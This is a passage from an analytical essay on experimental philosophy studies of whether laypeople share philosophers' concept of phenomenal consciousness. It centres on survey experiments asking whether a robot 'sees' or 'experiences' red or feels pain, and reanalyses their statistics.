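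This is a reasonable hypothesis, but other explanations fit too. The statement about dreams mentioned sleep, and people may have doubted that an android sleeps. Vivid imagining is a better test because it does not require sleep. Still, when a robot stops at red lights, we have a reason to say that it sees colours, but no comparable behaviour would give us a reason to say that it pictures them. People who sorted states only by their outward signs would therefore also separate imagining from seeing, a possibility that Sytsma and Machery's second condition is meant to exclude. A more direct test would be to describe a robot that displays what it has dreamed, including the colours, and ask people whether it experienced them. The existing results do make it harder to say that laypeople have no category of inner experience. They may have one that includes mental pictures and pains but that they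 seldom extend to ordinary seeing, such as looking at a tomato.

### Can a company feel regret?

In *Intuitions about consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tried to isolate the feeling itself by asking about companies, which make plans and decisions as people do but are physically nothing like a person. They found that phrases like "Microsoft decides" are common in written English, but found no comparable talk of Microsoft feeling happy or in pain. They also asked people to rate sentences from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1, while a sentence in which Acme was "feeling regret" averaged 2.8. The averages were 5.3 for being upset and 1.9 for feeling upset.

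Knobe and Prinz concluded that people accept that a company can regret something and object only to saying that it feels regret. If they are right, laypeople have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and use the word "feel" to express it. Both statements involve the same company and the same emotion, so a general difference between companies and people cannot explain the result.

The sentences also differed in whether they said what the emotion was about. Those without "feeling" said that Acme regretted *its recent decision* or was upset *about the court's recent ruling*, while those with "feeling" left these phrases out. Sytsma and Machery moved the phrases to the sentences with "feeling" and asked 51 students to rate the results. Now "Acme Corporation is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" averaged 3.9, and "Acme Corporation is upset" only 3.0. The ratings for regret also reversed,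 averaging 3.9 with "feeling" and 3.2 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the students may have rated "Acme Corporation regrets" lower because it is not a complete sentence. Still, the original effect disappeared when the phrases were moved, so it cannot be due to "feeling" alone.

Adam Arico's *Folk psychology, consciousness, and context effects* (2010) is the cleaner test because it varied the word "feeling" and the added context independently. His sentences described either McDonald's or a man called Donald as "upset" or "feeling upset", with or without the words "about the court's ruling". Reuter reports that including "feeling" had no effect on how natural a sentence sounded, while saying what the upset was about had a substantial effect. People did find it odder to call McDonald's upset than to call Donald upset, but mainly when the sentence gave no reason.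 Mentioning a court ruling makes it easy to read "McDonald's is upset" as business news rather than as a description of a company's mood.

The remaining evidence was that people accept "Acme intends to release a new product" far more readily than "Acme is now experiencing great joy". Sytsma and Machery replied that companies also cannot do what joyful people do, like smile and laugh. To show how much such limits could affect the ratings, they had 22 students rate sentences about behaviour. "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" averaged 6.2 and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" averaged 1.2, a gap as wide as the one between intending and feeling. "Acme Corporation has insomnia" averaged 2.0, and a separate group gave "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" 1.9. Insomnia is a familiar sign of depression, so people who doubt that a company can have insomnia have a reason to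 doubt that it can be depressed, even if they have no concept of phenomenal consciousness.

Knobe and Prinz had anticipated something like this objection, arguing that a company could be in a state that works much like depression if its departments responded to a cash shortage by halting their projects and reflecting on their mistakes. Sytsma and Machery answered that people reading about Acme are unlikely to imagine such an arrangement, so they wrote it into a story. In the story, a stockbroker defines depression as a slowdown that gives time to rethink, explains that Acme is in this state, and concludes either that Acme "is depressed" or that it "is feeling depressed". The 48 students' ratings averaged 4.1 for the first version and 4.0 for the second. With a sample of this size, the study had a good chance of detecting only a big difference, but Knobe and Prinz's theory predicts one.

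Knobe and Prinz also asked people about a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, make requests and complain. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, people gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 1.8 for Acme. Knobe and Prinz inferred that people don't think feelings require a humanlike body, but may object to attributing them to something made up of other agents. But as Sytsma and Machery point out, the chair also behaves like an individual with a mind of its own, so its high rating fits their explanation equally well.

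People who say a company regrets something may not even be talking about the company. Reuter describes an experiment in which Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) had participants replace a group's name with a pronoun. When the sentence ascribed a mental state, participants favoured a plural pronoun, as if they had the group's members in mind. They did so equally for intentional and phenomenal states. If they did have the members in mind, "Acme regrets its decision" may sound natural because the people who run Acme, who are presumably conscious, regret it.

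Sytsma and Machery concluded that companies are too unlike people to make a good comparison. An android such as Data from *Star Trek* would be too similar to people, since participants would probably attribute to it everything they attribute to a human. They proposed comparing a person with a simple robot that does not look human. Both would perform the same task, described in identical words, and the task would be one that indicates seeing red or feeling pain when a person does it. They admitted that participants might still assume the person could do things the robot could not, but thought this difference would probably be smaller than with a company.

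## What did Sytsma and Machery find?

In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) carried out the comparison they had proposed, and they argue that philosophers and laypeople have different conceptions of experience. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in 2010, and many later experiments repeat its first study in some form.

### The robot and the student

In each story, Jimmy, the robot, or Timmy, an ordinary student, had to find a red box among boxes of other colours and put it in front of the door. In half of the stories he succeeded, and the question was "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Timmy see red?" In the other half, the red box gave him an electric shock and he did not try to move it again, and the question was whether he felt pain. Each participant read one story, with a picture of the robot or the student, and answered one question on the usual seven-point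 scale.

Sytsma and Machery surveyed 671 people through a website called the Mental State Intuitions Study. They excluded 68 people whose biographical details were incomplete or whose comments revealed a misunderstanding. Some had thought that the shock wasn't painful or that the robot was under remote control, and some had taken "see red" to mean "be angry". The remaining 603 participants were between 18 and 68 years old, with an average age of about 33.

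Sytsma and Machery counted participants as philosophers if they had some graduate training in philosophy, or if they had completed or were working on an undergraduate major in it. This gave them 372 philosophers and 231 laypeople. The first group included both undergraduates and professors, but the results did not change when Sytsma and Machery counted only those with graduate training as philosophers. The lay group was also broad, and would have included a neuroscientist who had never studied philosophy.

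The table gives the mean answer to each question, the standard deviation (SD) and the number of people who answered (n).

| Question | Laypeople: mean | SD | n | Philosophers: mean | SD | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the robot see red? | 5.15 | 1.85 | 52 | 3.48 | 1.94 | 96 |
| Did the robot feel pain? | 2.54 | 1.99 | 59 | 2.02 | 1.53 | 100 |
| Did the student see red? | 5.98 | 1.25 | 55 | 5.90 | 1.46 | 92 |
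| Did the student feel pain? | 6.15 | 1.01 | 62 | 6.44 | 0.87 | 84 |

(The four groups of laypeople add up to 228, three short of the reported 231, which is too small a discrepancy to matter.)

Both laypeople and philosophers said that the student saw red and felt pain, and both denied that the robot felt pain. They disagreed about whether the robot saw red. The laypeople's mean rating was more than a point above the midpoint, "not sure", and the philosophers' was half a point below it. All eight means differed significantly from the midpoint.

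### From the answers to two conceptions

Sytsma and Machery predict that people who have the concept of phenomenal consciousness will treat its standard examples alike. Such people should deny both seeing red and feeling pain to a being they think lacks phenomenal consciousness, as a simple robot seems to. They should still attribute both states to the student, even though he behaves exactly as the robot does. Philosophers, who presumably have the concept if anyone does, answered this way on average. Laypeople attributed one state to the robot but not the other. Sytsma and Machery conclude that laypeople do not use the philosophers' concept when they think about experience.

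The philosophers' answers are a check on the method. If Sytsma and Machery had asked only laypeople, a critic could have objected that the stories failed to bring out the concept, and that nobody would have denied that the robot saw red. The philosophers' answers make this objection harder to defend.

Sytsma has since called the evidence preliminary, and the argument needs an extra assumption. As Wyrwa makes explicit, the prediction is that people will not regard the robot as phenomenally conscious. But a layperson might have the concept and think that a robot with a camera has visual experiences but no pains. That view is not absurd, since some people are born unable to feel pain but see perfectly well. Each participant answered only one question, so nobody told the researchers whether they thought the robot had any experiences at all. If most laypeople believed that it had visual experiences,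 their answers would be what we would expect from people who have the concept.

The answers about pain raise a different difficulty. Sytsma and Machery reason that, because the robot and the student behave alike, participants who treated them differently would have to be attending to the phenomenal side of the states. But laypeople did treat the two differently when asked about pain, with means of 2.54 for the robot and 6.15 for the student. By the same reasoning, they were attending to how pain feels, which again suggests that they have a concept of felt experience that leaves out ordinary seeing.

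Sytsma and Machery explain the contrast by valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. They explored valence in two further studies of smells and anger. In their reasoning about behaviour, they overlook the possibility that people deny pain to the robot because they think pain requires a living body.

### Philosophers distinguish the two states too

Sytsma says the philosophers treated feeling pain and seeing red "analogously". This is true in that both of their mean ratings for the robot were below 4, but they were much more confident that the robot felt no pain than that it did not see red.

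We can use the student as a baseline to measure how far each group separated the two states. For each state, we subtract the robot's mean from the student's to find how much being a robot counted against having that state. We then subtract the result for red from the result for pain. The calculation is not in the paper, but it requires only the published means:

Laypeople: (6.15 − 2.54) − (5.98 − 5.15) = 3.61 − 0.83 = 2.78

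Philosophers: (6.44 − 2.02) − (5.90 − 3.48) = 4.42 − 2.42 = 2.00

A group that treated the two states alike would score zero. The philosophers scored 2.00, which is closer to the laypeople's 2.78 than to zero. The difference between the groups is 0.78 points, with a standard error of about 0.52, calculated from the published standard deviations. If philosophers and laypeople separated the states equally, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in seven. The paper's own analysis is consistent with this. The 0.78 measures the three-way interaction between agent, mental state and philosophical training. Sytsma and Machery report no such interaction, though they do report an effect of each factor and an interaction between each pair.

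Using the student as a baseline affects the answer. If we compare only the two questions about the robot, the gap between red and pain is 2.61 points for laypeople and 1.46 for philosophers. Chance would produce a difference this large between the groups only about one time in a hundred. The baseline reduces the difference mainly because philosophers were surer that the student felt pain than that he saw red. It allows for a general reluctance to give a firm yes to "saw red", but the answers about the student cluster near the top of the scale, where differences are hard to detect. So there is some evidence that laypeople separate the two states more sharply than philosophers do, though philosophers clearly separate them too.

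Effect sizes lead to the same conclusion, although one of the published figures seems to be wrong. Sytsma and Machery report an effect size of 0.87 for the difference between laypeople's answers about the robot seeing red and about the robot feeling pain. The measure they use, Cohen's d, is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The published means and standard deviations give a larger value:

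d = (5.15 − 2.54) / 1.926 ≈ 1.36

They report a t-value of 7.12 for the same difference. This fits an effect size of 1.36, whereas 0.87 would have given a t-value of about 4.6. The figure of 0.87 does fit the comparison between laypeople and philosophers on whether the robot saw red, so they may have attached it to the wrong pair of means. The correction strengthens their finding about laypeople. But the same formula gives an effect size of 0.84 for the difference between philosophers' two answers about the robot, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

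The contrast between laypeople and philosophers therefore depends largely on which side of the midpoint each group's mean answer about the robot seeing red falls. Participants knew that the midpoint, 4, meant "not sure", so the laypeople's mean of 5.15 leans towards yes and the philosophers' mean of 3.48 leans towards no. But the philosophers' mean is only about a quarter of a standard deviation below the midpoint, and their answers varied widely. Given that mean and spread, at least 13 of the 96 philosophers must have answered on the "yes" side, and the actual number was probably a good deal higher.

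This weakens the prediction the argument relies on. If people who have the concept can answer so differently about seeing red and feeling pain, the same pattern in laypeople is not enough to show that they lack it. The stronger evidence for two conceptions is that laypeople and philosophers disagreed about whether the robot saw red, with mean answers 1.67 points apart.

### Does the finding hold up?

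In the XPhi Replicability Project, twenty teams in eight countries repeated a representative sample of 40 experimental philosophy studies published between 2003 and 2015. About 70 per cent of the results replicated. The sample included Sytsma and Machery's paper. According to Wyrwa, laypeople in the new study were again more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red.

The replication matters more than another demonstration that people deny pain to robots, because the case for two conceptions depends mostly on the disagreement about seeing red. That disagreement is now unlikely to have been a fluke of the original sample. However, a direct replication repeats any flaws in the stories and questions, so it cannot show whether the participants understood "see red" as the researchers intended.

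Sytsma and Machery also checked whether laypeople would change their minds if they thought more carefully. The philosopher Brian Talbot had objected that the original answers came from quick, automatic judgement, and that only reflective judgement is relevant to whether people have the concept. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma summarises the three studies he and Machery replied with. All three asked whether Jimmy saw blue, which also avoids confusion with "see red" in the sense of getting angry.

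In the first study, participants read about Jimmy and then took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. Most said that Jimmy saw blue, and their test scores did not correlate with their answers. In the second, participants took the test first, which was meant to put reflective people in a careful frame of mind. Most of those who had solved at least one problem still said that Jimmy saw blue. In the third, participants read the story on a very poor printout, because earlier research had found that people reason more carefully when text is hard to read. Most again said that Jimmy saw blue.

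These studies make it unlikely that haste alone explains why laypeople say the robot sees. They are less informative about the effect of prolonged thought, because solving a puzzle takes a minute or two, while some of the philosophers had presumably been thinking about the mind for years.

### Training or self-selection?

Philosophers may have answered differently because of their training. Sytsma suspects that this training affects how they interpret their experiences. Someone who has learned to think of redness as a quality of mental states has a reason to deny that a simple robot sees red, even if it sorts boxes well.

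The difference may also have existed before the training. People who already find experience puzzling may be more likely to study philosophy, and those who don't may drop the subject after one course. Sytsma and Machery questioned each person only once, so their study cannot separate the effects of training from self-selection. Their check on people with graduate training does not help much, because the results would be the same whether philosophy attracted people who already had the concept or students acquired it early in their degrees.

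The philosophers were also more likely to be men (71 per cent, compared with 46 per cent of the laypeople). Both groups had chosen to take part in a study with "mental state intuitions" in its name, and philosophers outnumbered everyone else. The website may well have attracted philosophers with a particular interest in the mind, who would be the most likely to know the standard arguments about robots and qualia. It may also have attracted laypeople who were unusually interested in such questions.

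Some of the difference could come from philosophers being more sceptical about machines in general. They gave lower ratings than laypeople for the robot's pain as well as for its seeing red. The difference for pain was 0.52 points, less than a third of the difference for red, so that much scepticism would leave most of the disagreement about red unexplained. But this may underestimate the philosophers' scepticism, because laypeople's ratings for pain were already low, which left philosophers less room to go lower.

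Philosophers often complain that psychologists' and neuroscientists' theories of consciousness miss the hard problem. Sytsma and Machery suspect that many of these scientists do not think of experience as phenomenal, even though they have probably considered carefully what it is like to see red or feel pain. If they are right, careful attention to experience is not enough to give someone the concept, and philosophers more likely have it because of their training or the kind of people philosophy attracts. Koch is a clear exception, but the suspicion would be easy to test by giving the same stories to vision and pain researchers with no training in philosophy.

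It makes little difference to the obviousness claim whether training or self-selection is responsible. If the answers do measure who has the concept, many conscious people lack it either way. The distinction matters more for how far philosophers should trust their own sense that phenomenal consciousness is obvious. If they had the concept before they studied philosophy, they did not get it from philosophical theory, and they could reasonably suggest that other people have overlooked something. If they acquired it through training, Sytsma's suspicion becomes more plausible, though training can also help people notice what is really there, as birdwatchers learn to tell apart songs that once sounded the same. Asking students about Jimmy before and after their first course in the philosophy of mind would show whether their answers change, but not whether the course taught them to notice something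 or only to accept a theory.

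## Did people mean only that the robot could detect red?

The case for two conceptions depends mostly on whether people think that Jimmy saw red. Laypeople tended to say he did and philosophers that he didn't, but the two groups may have understood the question differently. "Sees red" can mean picking out red things (the informational reading) or having an experience of red (the phenomenal reading). A camera connected to a computer can pick out red things, but few people think it has experiences. If laypeople had the informational reading in mind and philosophers the phenomenal one, both groups could have the concept of phenomenal consciousness and agree that a simple robot experiences nothing. Sytsma calls this the ambiguity objection and considers it the most prominent response to his work with Machery.

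The objection fits the published averages well. In everyday English we can say that a security camera saw the burglar, but we don't normally say that a machine feels pain when it registers damage. Laypeople who read about the electric shock would therefore have to think about feeling, and they would deny it to the robot, as philosophers do. Philosophers would think of experience even when the question is about red, because seeing red is a stock example in their literature. Chalmers uses seeing a shade of red and feeling a kind of pain to explain what phenomenal states are. Someone who has read a dozen such passages will probably recognise the example even in a story about boxes.

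### Seeing without experience

In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) conclude that in one sense, which they call relational, a creature can see the redness of a thing without having any experience. Butterflies can see yellow and can recognise colours under different lighting (colour constancy), but McLaughlin and Rose doubt that there is anything it is like to be a butterfly. They also mention blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to things they report not seeing. They credit the philosopher David Rosenthal with drawing a similar distinction in comments on a paper by Machery. Chalmers makes the related point that most words in this area have several meanings.

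McLaughlin and Rose certainly have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, yet they think some existing robots can arguably see in some sense. They could consistently say that Jimmy saw red, so a layperson who says this may have the concept too.

Sytsma and Machery anticipated the objection and replied that if "sees red" were ambiguous, people should divide roughly evenly over whether Jimmy saw red, but most laypeople said that he did. McLaughlin and Rose answer that the story favours the relational reading, so there is no reason to expect an even split. They seem to be right. "Bank" has two meanings, but people readily understand a sentence about fishing from the bank. Similarly, Jimmy's story is about finding a box by its colour and does not mention how anything looks to him.

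The philosophers read the same story, so a defender of the objection has to suppose that their training affected their reading more than the context did. That is plausible, though it may not have been true of all of them. A mixture of readings would help explain why their answers varied so much.

The spread of the laypeople's answers also fits a mixture of readings. Timmy, the student, sees red on either reading, so people who take the words differently should agree about him but disagree about Jimmy, the robot. The standard deviation was larger for the robot (1.85) than for the student (1.25). This is weak evidence, though, because most answers about the student were near the top of the scale, where there is little room to vary, and people may be less certain about robots.

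### Offering people other verbs

Another way to test the objection is to let people describe what Jimmy did in other words. Fiala, Arico and Nichols (2014) did this in *You, Robot* because the original results seemed to conflict with their theory that people attribute mental states through two processes. A fast, automatic process classifies something as an agent if, for example, it has a face or reacts to its surroundings, and then inclines us to attribute many kinds of mental states to it, including pain. Slower, deliberate reasoning can override that inclination. Since Jimmy reacts to his surroundings, people should be somewhat inclined to say that he feels pain. Fiala and colleagues think people deny it after reflecting on the commonplace that robots have no feelings, but they also expected such reflection to make people reluctant to attribute any mental state to a robot. Most laypeople,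 however, had said that Jimmy saw red.

Fiala and colleagues suspected that people said Jimmy saw red only because the question gave them no other way to report that he had processed information about colour. Sytsma replies that there was less to explain than they thought, because the commonplace about robots concerns pain and emotion, not sight. In a further study he ran with Machery, some participants read that Jimmy had a monitor displaying a face with changing expressions. With or without the face, people tended to say that he saw blue and to deny that he felt pain.

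Fiala and colleagues reused the original stories about Jimmy and Timmy, with a green box as the target. Participants selected every statement that seemed right to them from a list of five: that Jimmy (or Timmy) detected green, saw green, located the green box, identified the green box and moved the red box. The last statement was there to catch careless readers. "Jimmy saw green" was selected by 7 of 25 people (28 per cent), and "Timmy saw green" by 16 of 28 (57 per cent). Wyrwa summarises the result as showing that laypeople spoke of detecting or identifying a colour more often than of seeing it. Fiala and colleagues concluded that most people do not think that Jimmy sees, and that asking only about seeing had inflated the original answers.

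However, Sytsma points out that the answers about Timmy are puzzling. Timmy is an ordinary student who has just found the green box by its colour, yet 43 per cent of participants did not select the statement that he saw green, and half did not select the one that he detected green. Sytsma infers that something about the list discouraged people from selecting true statements, and that it probably affected the answers about Jimmy too.

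He suggests several causes. The "detected" and "saw" statements mentioned only a colour, while the others mentioned a box, and it may sound odd to say that someone saw a property when you could say that he found a thing. "Detected" also came just before "saw", so people who thought the two words meant the same thing may have selected "detected" and moved on, especially if they suspected that at least one statement on the list had to be wrong. Finally, the sample was small and not limited to laypeople.

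Sytsma ran the experiment four more times, with native English speakers who had at most minimal training in philosophy. The target was now blue, and Jimmy repeated the task on three consecutive days without a mistake. The table shows how many participants who read about Jimmy said he saw green in the original experiment, and how many said he saw blue or the blue box in the reruns.

| Version of the list | Said that Jimmy "saw" |
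|---|---|
| Fiala and colleagues' original | 28% (7 of 25) |
| Same wording and order, laypeople only | 42% (21 of 50) |
| "Saw the blue box" instead of "saw blue" | 55% (29 of 53) |
| "Saw" moved to the top, "detected" to fourth place | about 60% (24 or 27 of 42) |
| "Detected" removed | 69% (44 of 64) |

The counts for the last three versions are calculated from Sytsma's published test statistics. When "saw" was listed first, the statistics imply that 24 people chose one of the two verbs and 27 the other, but they do not show which verb 27 people chose.

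Sytsma thinks the steady rise confirms his suspicions about the list. The samples are too small to show what each change contributed, because chance could easily produce a difference as large as any single step. But fewer than one time in a hundred would chance produce a rise as large as the one from 42 to 69 per cent. Without "detected" on the list, significantly more than half of the participants said that Jimmy saw the box, although they could have said only that he identified or located it.

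Sytsma replicated another of Fiala and colleagues' findings using their wording. He found that 27 of 40 people said that Timmy saw blue, about 25 percentage points more than said so of Jimmy, compared with a gap of 29 points in the original study. A gap as large as Sytsma's would occur by chance only two or three times in a hundred. This is a problem for the simplest version of the ambiguity objection, that everyone took "saw" to mean only "picked out". Jimmy and Timmy perform the same task equally well, so people should then have said "saw" equally often of both. Some laypeople apparently think that seeing requires more than picking out a color. They may think it requires an experience, as many philosophers do, or they may just think it requires eyes.

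### What the extra verbs show

In the reruns, most people still said that Jimmy saw the box when they could also say that he detected it. This undermines Fiala and colleagues' explanation that people originally said "saw" only for want of another word, but "saw" is still ambiguous. On the informational reading, Jimmy both detected the box and saw it, so someone who reads it that way has no reason to choose between the two statements. Similarly, we might agree that a calculator computed the sum of two numbers and worked out the answer, without supposing that it thought about them.

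Sytsma suggests that some people left out "saw" because they understood "detect" as a synonym for "see" in this context, but this explanation helps his opponents. If laypeople use "saw" to mean "detected", they are using it informationally, as the objection claims. Sytsma could answer that laypeople have only one idea of seeing, so the word is not ambiguous for them. That is possible, but someone who has both ideas and thought the informational one was relevant would have selected the same statements.

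The lists are also an imprecise measure of what people believed. When "saw" was at the top, at least 15 of the 42 people did not select the statement that Jimmy detected the blue box, although he had found it every time. They can hardly have believed that he failed to detect it. More likely, they selected only the descriptions that seemed most apt. If so, someone who left out "saw" was not necessarily denying that Jimmy saw. The totals for each verb also don't show how many people selected both.

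Sytsma makes two further points about the original study. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, so anyone who thought that Jimmy only did something like seeing could have chosen a number near the middle. Participants also explained their answers. If many had said yes just to acknowledge that Jimmy processed information, they should have mentioned it, but Sytsma reports that they did not. This is good evidence that participants considered their answers accurate. However, someone who takes "see" to mean "pick out by sight" would also consider a plain yes accurate. They would probably explain it by saying that Jimmy moved the right box, and someone who believed that Jimmy had visual experiences might say the same.

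### Teaching people what an experiencer is

In another version of the objection, Peressini (2014) argues in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* that it may not make sense to ask people whether a robot sees red or feels frustrated unless they already regard it as something that has experiences. This helps to explain why laypeople might take "see" informationally. A participant who assumes that Jimmy has no inner life can still interpret the question whether he saw red as being about his ability to sort boxes, and then the answer is obviously yes.

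In *There is nothing it is like to see red*, Peressini later developed the distinction into a criticism of philosophers. He argues that they wrongly treat "something it is like" as a property of particular mental states, when it belongs to a being as a whole. Nagel's famous question was what it is like to be a bat. If Peressini is right, whether people group seeing red with feeling pain is a poor test of whether they understand phenomenal consciousness, and it would be better to ask which beings they think have an inner life.

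Peressini ran experiments on how people understand both experience and experiencers. His results partly support each side. He found that laypeople's conception of experience differs from the standard philosophical one, as Sytsma and Machery had claimed. But he also found that their intuitions support a conception of qualia, although one on which qualia are physical.

This second finding would matter a good deal if it held up. The broad use of "qualia" leaves open whether qualia are physical, so people who think of them as physical could still have the concept that the obviousness claim requires. They would disagree with some philosophers about what qualia are, and they might see no special problem in explaining qualia.

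However, the participants first received instructions on how to understand "experiencer" and "non-experiencer". Wyrwa objects that the study therefore measured how people use these new concepts, not how they thought about consciousness beforehand. The objection is strong if the question is whether laypeople have an implicit concept, because they may have learned the distinction from the instructions. But they may also have drawn the distinction already and learned only the names for it, and their answers could have been the same in either case. If people understood the distinction easily, that would at least suggest that the concept is learnable, and it might even support Schwitzgebel's view that a few examples are enough to bring the right category to mind. In a reply to Peressini, Sytsma argues that the new data do not undermine his and Machery's conclusion.

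Researchers therefore face a dilemma, which Wyrwa describes as how to point to the phenomenal side of a mental state without teaching people about it. Participants may take everyday words like "see" to refer only to detecting information, but researchers who explain what they mean may teach the concept they are testing for. Sytsma and Ozdemir tried a compromise by asking whether the robot "experienced red". But if Reuter is right that English has no everyday term for phenomenal consciousness, no ordinary verb can guarantee that participants will understand the question in the phenomenal sense.

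A different kind of story might avoid the dilemma. Researchers could describe a woman with blindsight who reliably picks out the red box but insists that she has no visual experience of it, and ask whether she saw red. The answer would be yes on the informational reading and no on the phenomenal one, and doubts about robots would not matter because she is human. Laypeople who said no would be treating experience as necessary for seeing. Those who said yes would be using "see" informationally, though they might still have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. The story would have to make clear that the woman is right about her own experience, or people might suppose that she saw red without realising it.

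### Would the objection save the obviousness claim?

If laypeople took "see red" informationally, their answers about Jimmy are not evidence either way about whether they have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. The answers may still be mildly embarrassing for anyone who thinks the concept is obvious. Seeing red is a standard example of a phenomenal state, so it is a little surprising that most laypeople, when asked whether a robot saw red, would think only about its ability to sort boxes.

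This isn't very surprising, though, because what people think about when they hear a question depends on why someone would ask it. A driving instructor who asks "Did you see that cyclist?" wants to know whether the learner noticed the cyclist. The learner says yes without thinking about her visual experience, but we would not conclude that she is unaware of having any.

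## What did Sytsma and Ozdemir add?

Sytsma and Ozdemir asked people whether the robot "experienced" red, rather than whether it "saw" red, because "see" might make people think of detecting things. They reported the answers in *No Problem*, which they wrote in 2019 for a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on Chalmers's meta-problem. They used the experiment to reply to the ambiguity objection and to support their argument that most people do not find consciousness puzzling in the way Chalmers supposes.

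### From a missing concept to a missing puzzle

Chalmers holds that problem intuitions are common well beyond philosophy. In a passage that Wyrwa quotes, he also holds that near-universal factors help to explain these intuitions "where they are present". The second claim could be true even if the first is false. Similarly, most people would experience the illusion that one of two equal lines is longer if they saw the right drawing, but those who have never seen such a drawing have never had the illusion.

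Sytsma and Ozdemir argue against the first claim. If people must recognise the phenomenal side of experience before it can puzzle them, and most laypeople do not recognise it, then it does not puzzle most laypeople. Wyrwa explains that there would then be no meta-problem, or at least that Chalmers would need to rephrase it so that it no longer applies to laypeople.

The argument is indirect, because Sytsma and Ozdemir asked people what a robot sees, not whether consciousness is hard to explain. In January 2019, they posted a version of the paper with the subtitle "Evidence that Problem Intuitions Are Not Widespread". By May they had changed the subtitle to "Evidence that the Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness is Not Widespread", which describes the evidence better, but the abstract was the same.

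*Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (Díaz, 2021) describes contrary evidence that Sytsma and Ozdemir also had to address. Gottlieb and Lombrozo asked people whether science would someday fully explain various phenomena, and people were more doubtful about those that involve subjective experience. This suggests that people do have problem intuitions. Sytsma and Ozdemir objected to the study, but it was the only direct test of these intuitions at the time.

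The premise about recognition is plausible, but it does not require people to recognise phenomenal consciousness in general. A man who wonders why a kick in the shin hurts, when it could have just made him pull his leg away, has a problem intuition about pain, even if he doesn't think pain has anything in common with seeing red. Chalmers made a similar reply to Sytsma and Ozdemir. The answers about pain also fit their argument less well than the answers about colour. If laypeople denied in 2010 that the robot felt pain because they thought there is more to pain than reacting to damage, they were close to finding pain hard to explain.

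### "Did Jimmy experience red?"

Sytsma and Ozdemir kept the four questions from 2010 and added four more, in which the robot or the human "experienced" red or pain. According to Wyrwa, they expected the new verb to make laypeople think about experiences even if "see" and "feel" did not, because "experience" so often describes phenomenal consciousness.

Laypeople tended to say that the robot both saw and experienced red, but they were reluctant to say that it felt or experienced pain. Reuter reports that the average rating for "experienced red" did not differ significantly from the rating for the original wording.

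A difference that is not significant may still be real, so it matters how big a difference the ambiguity objection predicts. If laypeople have the philosophers' concept and "experience" brings it to mind, their mean should drop to about the philosophers' level, which in 2010 was 1.67 points lower. Suppose that only 50 people had answered each question, and that their answers had varied as much as laypeople's did in 2010. The standard error of the difference would then be

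1.85 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.37

A drop of 1.67 points is about four and a half standard errors, so even a study of that size would almost certainly have detected it. Wyrwa counts the 2019 experiment among the few in this field with enough participants for high statistical power. The new verb therefore probably did not make most people change their reading of the question.

A study with 50 people per question would fail to detect a smaller drop, of half a point, about three times in four. A drop of that size would occur if one person in eight switched to the phenomenal reading and each of them moved from a fairly confident yes (6) to a fairly confident no (2). So the result is compatible with a minority of laypeople thinking of experience as philosophers do when the wording encourages it.

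### Does "experience" remove the ambiguity?

Reuter takes the similar ratings to suggest that people understand "seeing red" in the phenomenal sense. But people would also have rated "saw red" and "experienced red" similarly if they understood both phrases in the informational sense. The ambiguity objection would then apply equally to both.

The new wording works only if laypeople use "experience" as philosophers do. Sytsma and Fischer, in *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*, later found that laypeople rarely do. Someone who uses the word mainly for knowledge and events might take "Did Jimmy experience red?" to mean "Did Jimmy come across something red?" and answer yes, because Jimmy had to find the red box.

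The new question about pain also sounds more natural than the one about red. A nurse might ask whether a patient is experiencing any pain, and the patient would take this as a formal way of asking whether anything hurts. Hardly anyone asks whether a person is experiencing red. Participants who found the phrase strange probably interpreted it as the nearest ordinary question, whether Jimmy saw red. If they read "experience red" as "see red" and "experience pain" as "feel pain", they would give the same answers to the new questions as to the old ones, whatever they believe about robots.

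If the wording did work, there is a further difficulty, because participants would need the concept of phenomenal consciousness to understand "experienced red" in the phenomenal sense, and Sytsma and Ozdemir say most of them lack it. The participants' answers would then show that they have the concept and believe that a simple robot can have visual experiences. That belief may be mistaken, but people can have a concept and be wrong about what it applies to, just as someone who thinks whales are fish still has the concept of a fish.

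Sytsma and Ozdemir can avoid this difficulty by arguing conditionally. If laypeople have the concept, then "experience" should bring it to mind, and they should deny that a simple robot experiences red. They don't deny it, so they lack the concept. This argument is better, and it is fair to use against Chalmers, who himself uses "experience" as a synonym for phenomenal consciousness. But both intermediate steps are doubtful. The corpus evidence counts against the first. The second assumes that people with the concept would deny that Jimmy has visual experience, which the philosophers' answers in 2010 support only modestly.

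If Chalmers rejects the first step because "experience" is ambiguous too, he has to give up the idea that everyday English has a clear word for phenomenal consciousness. He can still hold that people have an implicit concept of it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that laypeople have an explicit concept than against the claim that they have any concept.

Researchers could test how people use the verb "experienced" by asking about something that nobody is likely to credit with a mind, such as the scanner that paint shops use to read the colour of a chip so that staff can match it. If people say that the scanner "experienced red", they are using the verb in an informational sense, and their answers about Jimmy provide little evidence about phenomenal consciousness. If they deny it but still say that Jimmy experienced red, they must think that the robot has something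 the scanner lacks, and researchers could ask what it is.

### Evidence from other cultures

Sytsma and Ozdemir describe their experiment as cross-cultural. A result from one country would be poor support for the claim that the concept is "not widespread", which is about how many people have it. Americans, for example, might say that robots see because of the films they grew up with. If people with different films and religions answer the same way, such explanations become less likely. Refuting the obviousness claim does not require a cross-cultural study, because that claim would be false if most laypeople in a single country lacked the concept.

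The supplement to Sytsma and Snater's study of imagined duplicates divides the ratings by region and native language, which gives some idea of how much the answers vary. The participants were 25 years old on average, and nine in ten had no training in philosophy. The study recruited them through advertisements for a personality test, which has an advantage over a website about mental state intuitions because the people it attracts have not come to discuss the mind. The table shows the average ratings for the android duplicate, with the last row calculated from the two above it.

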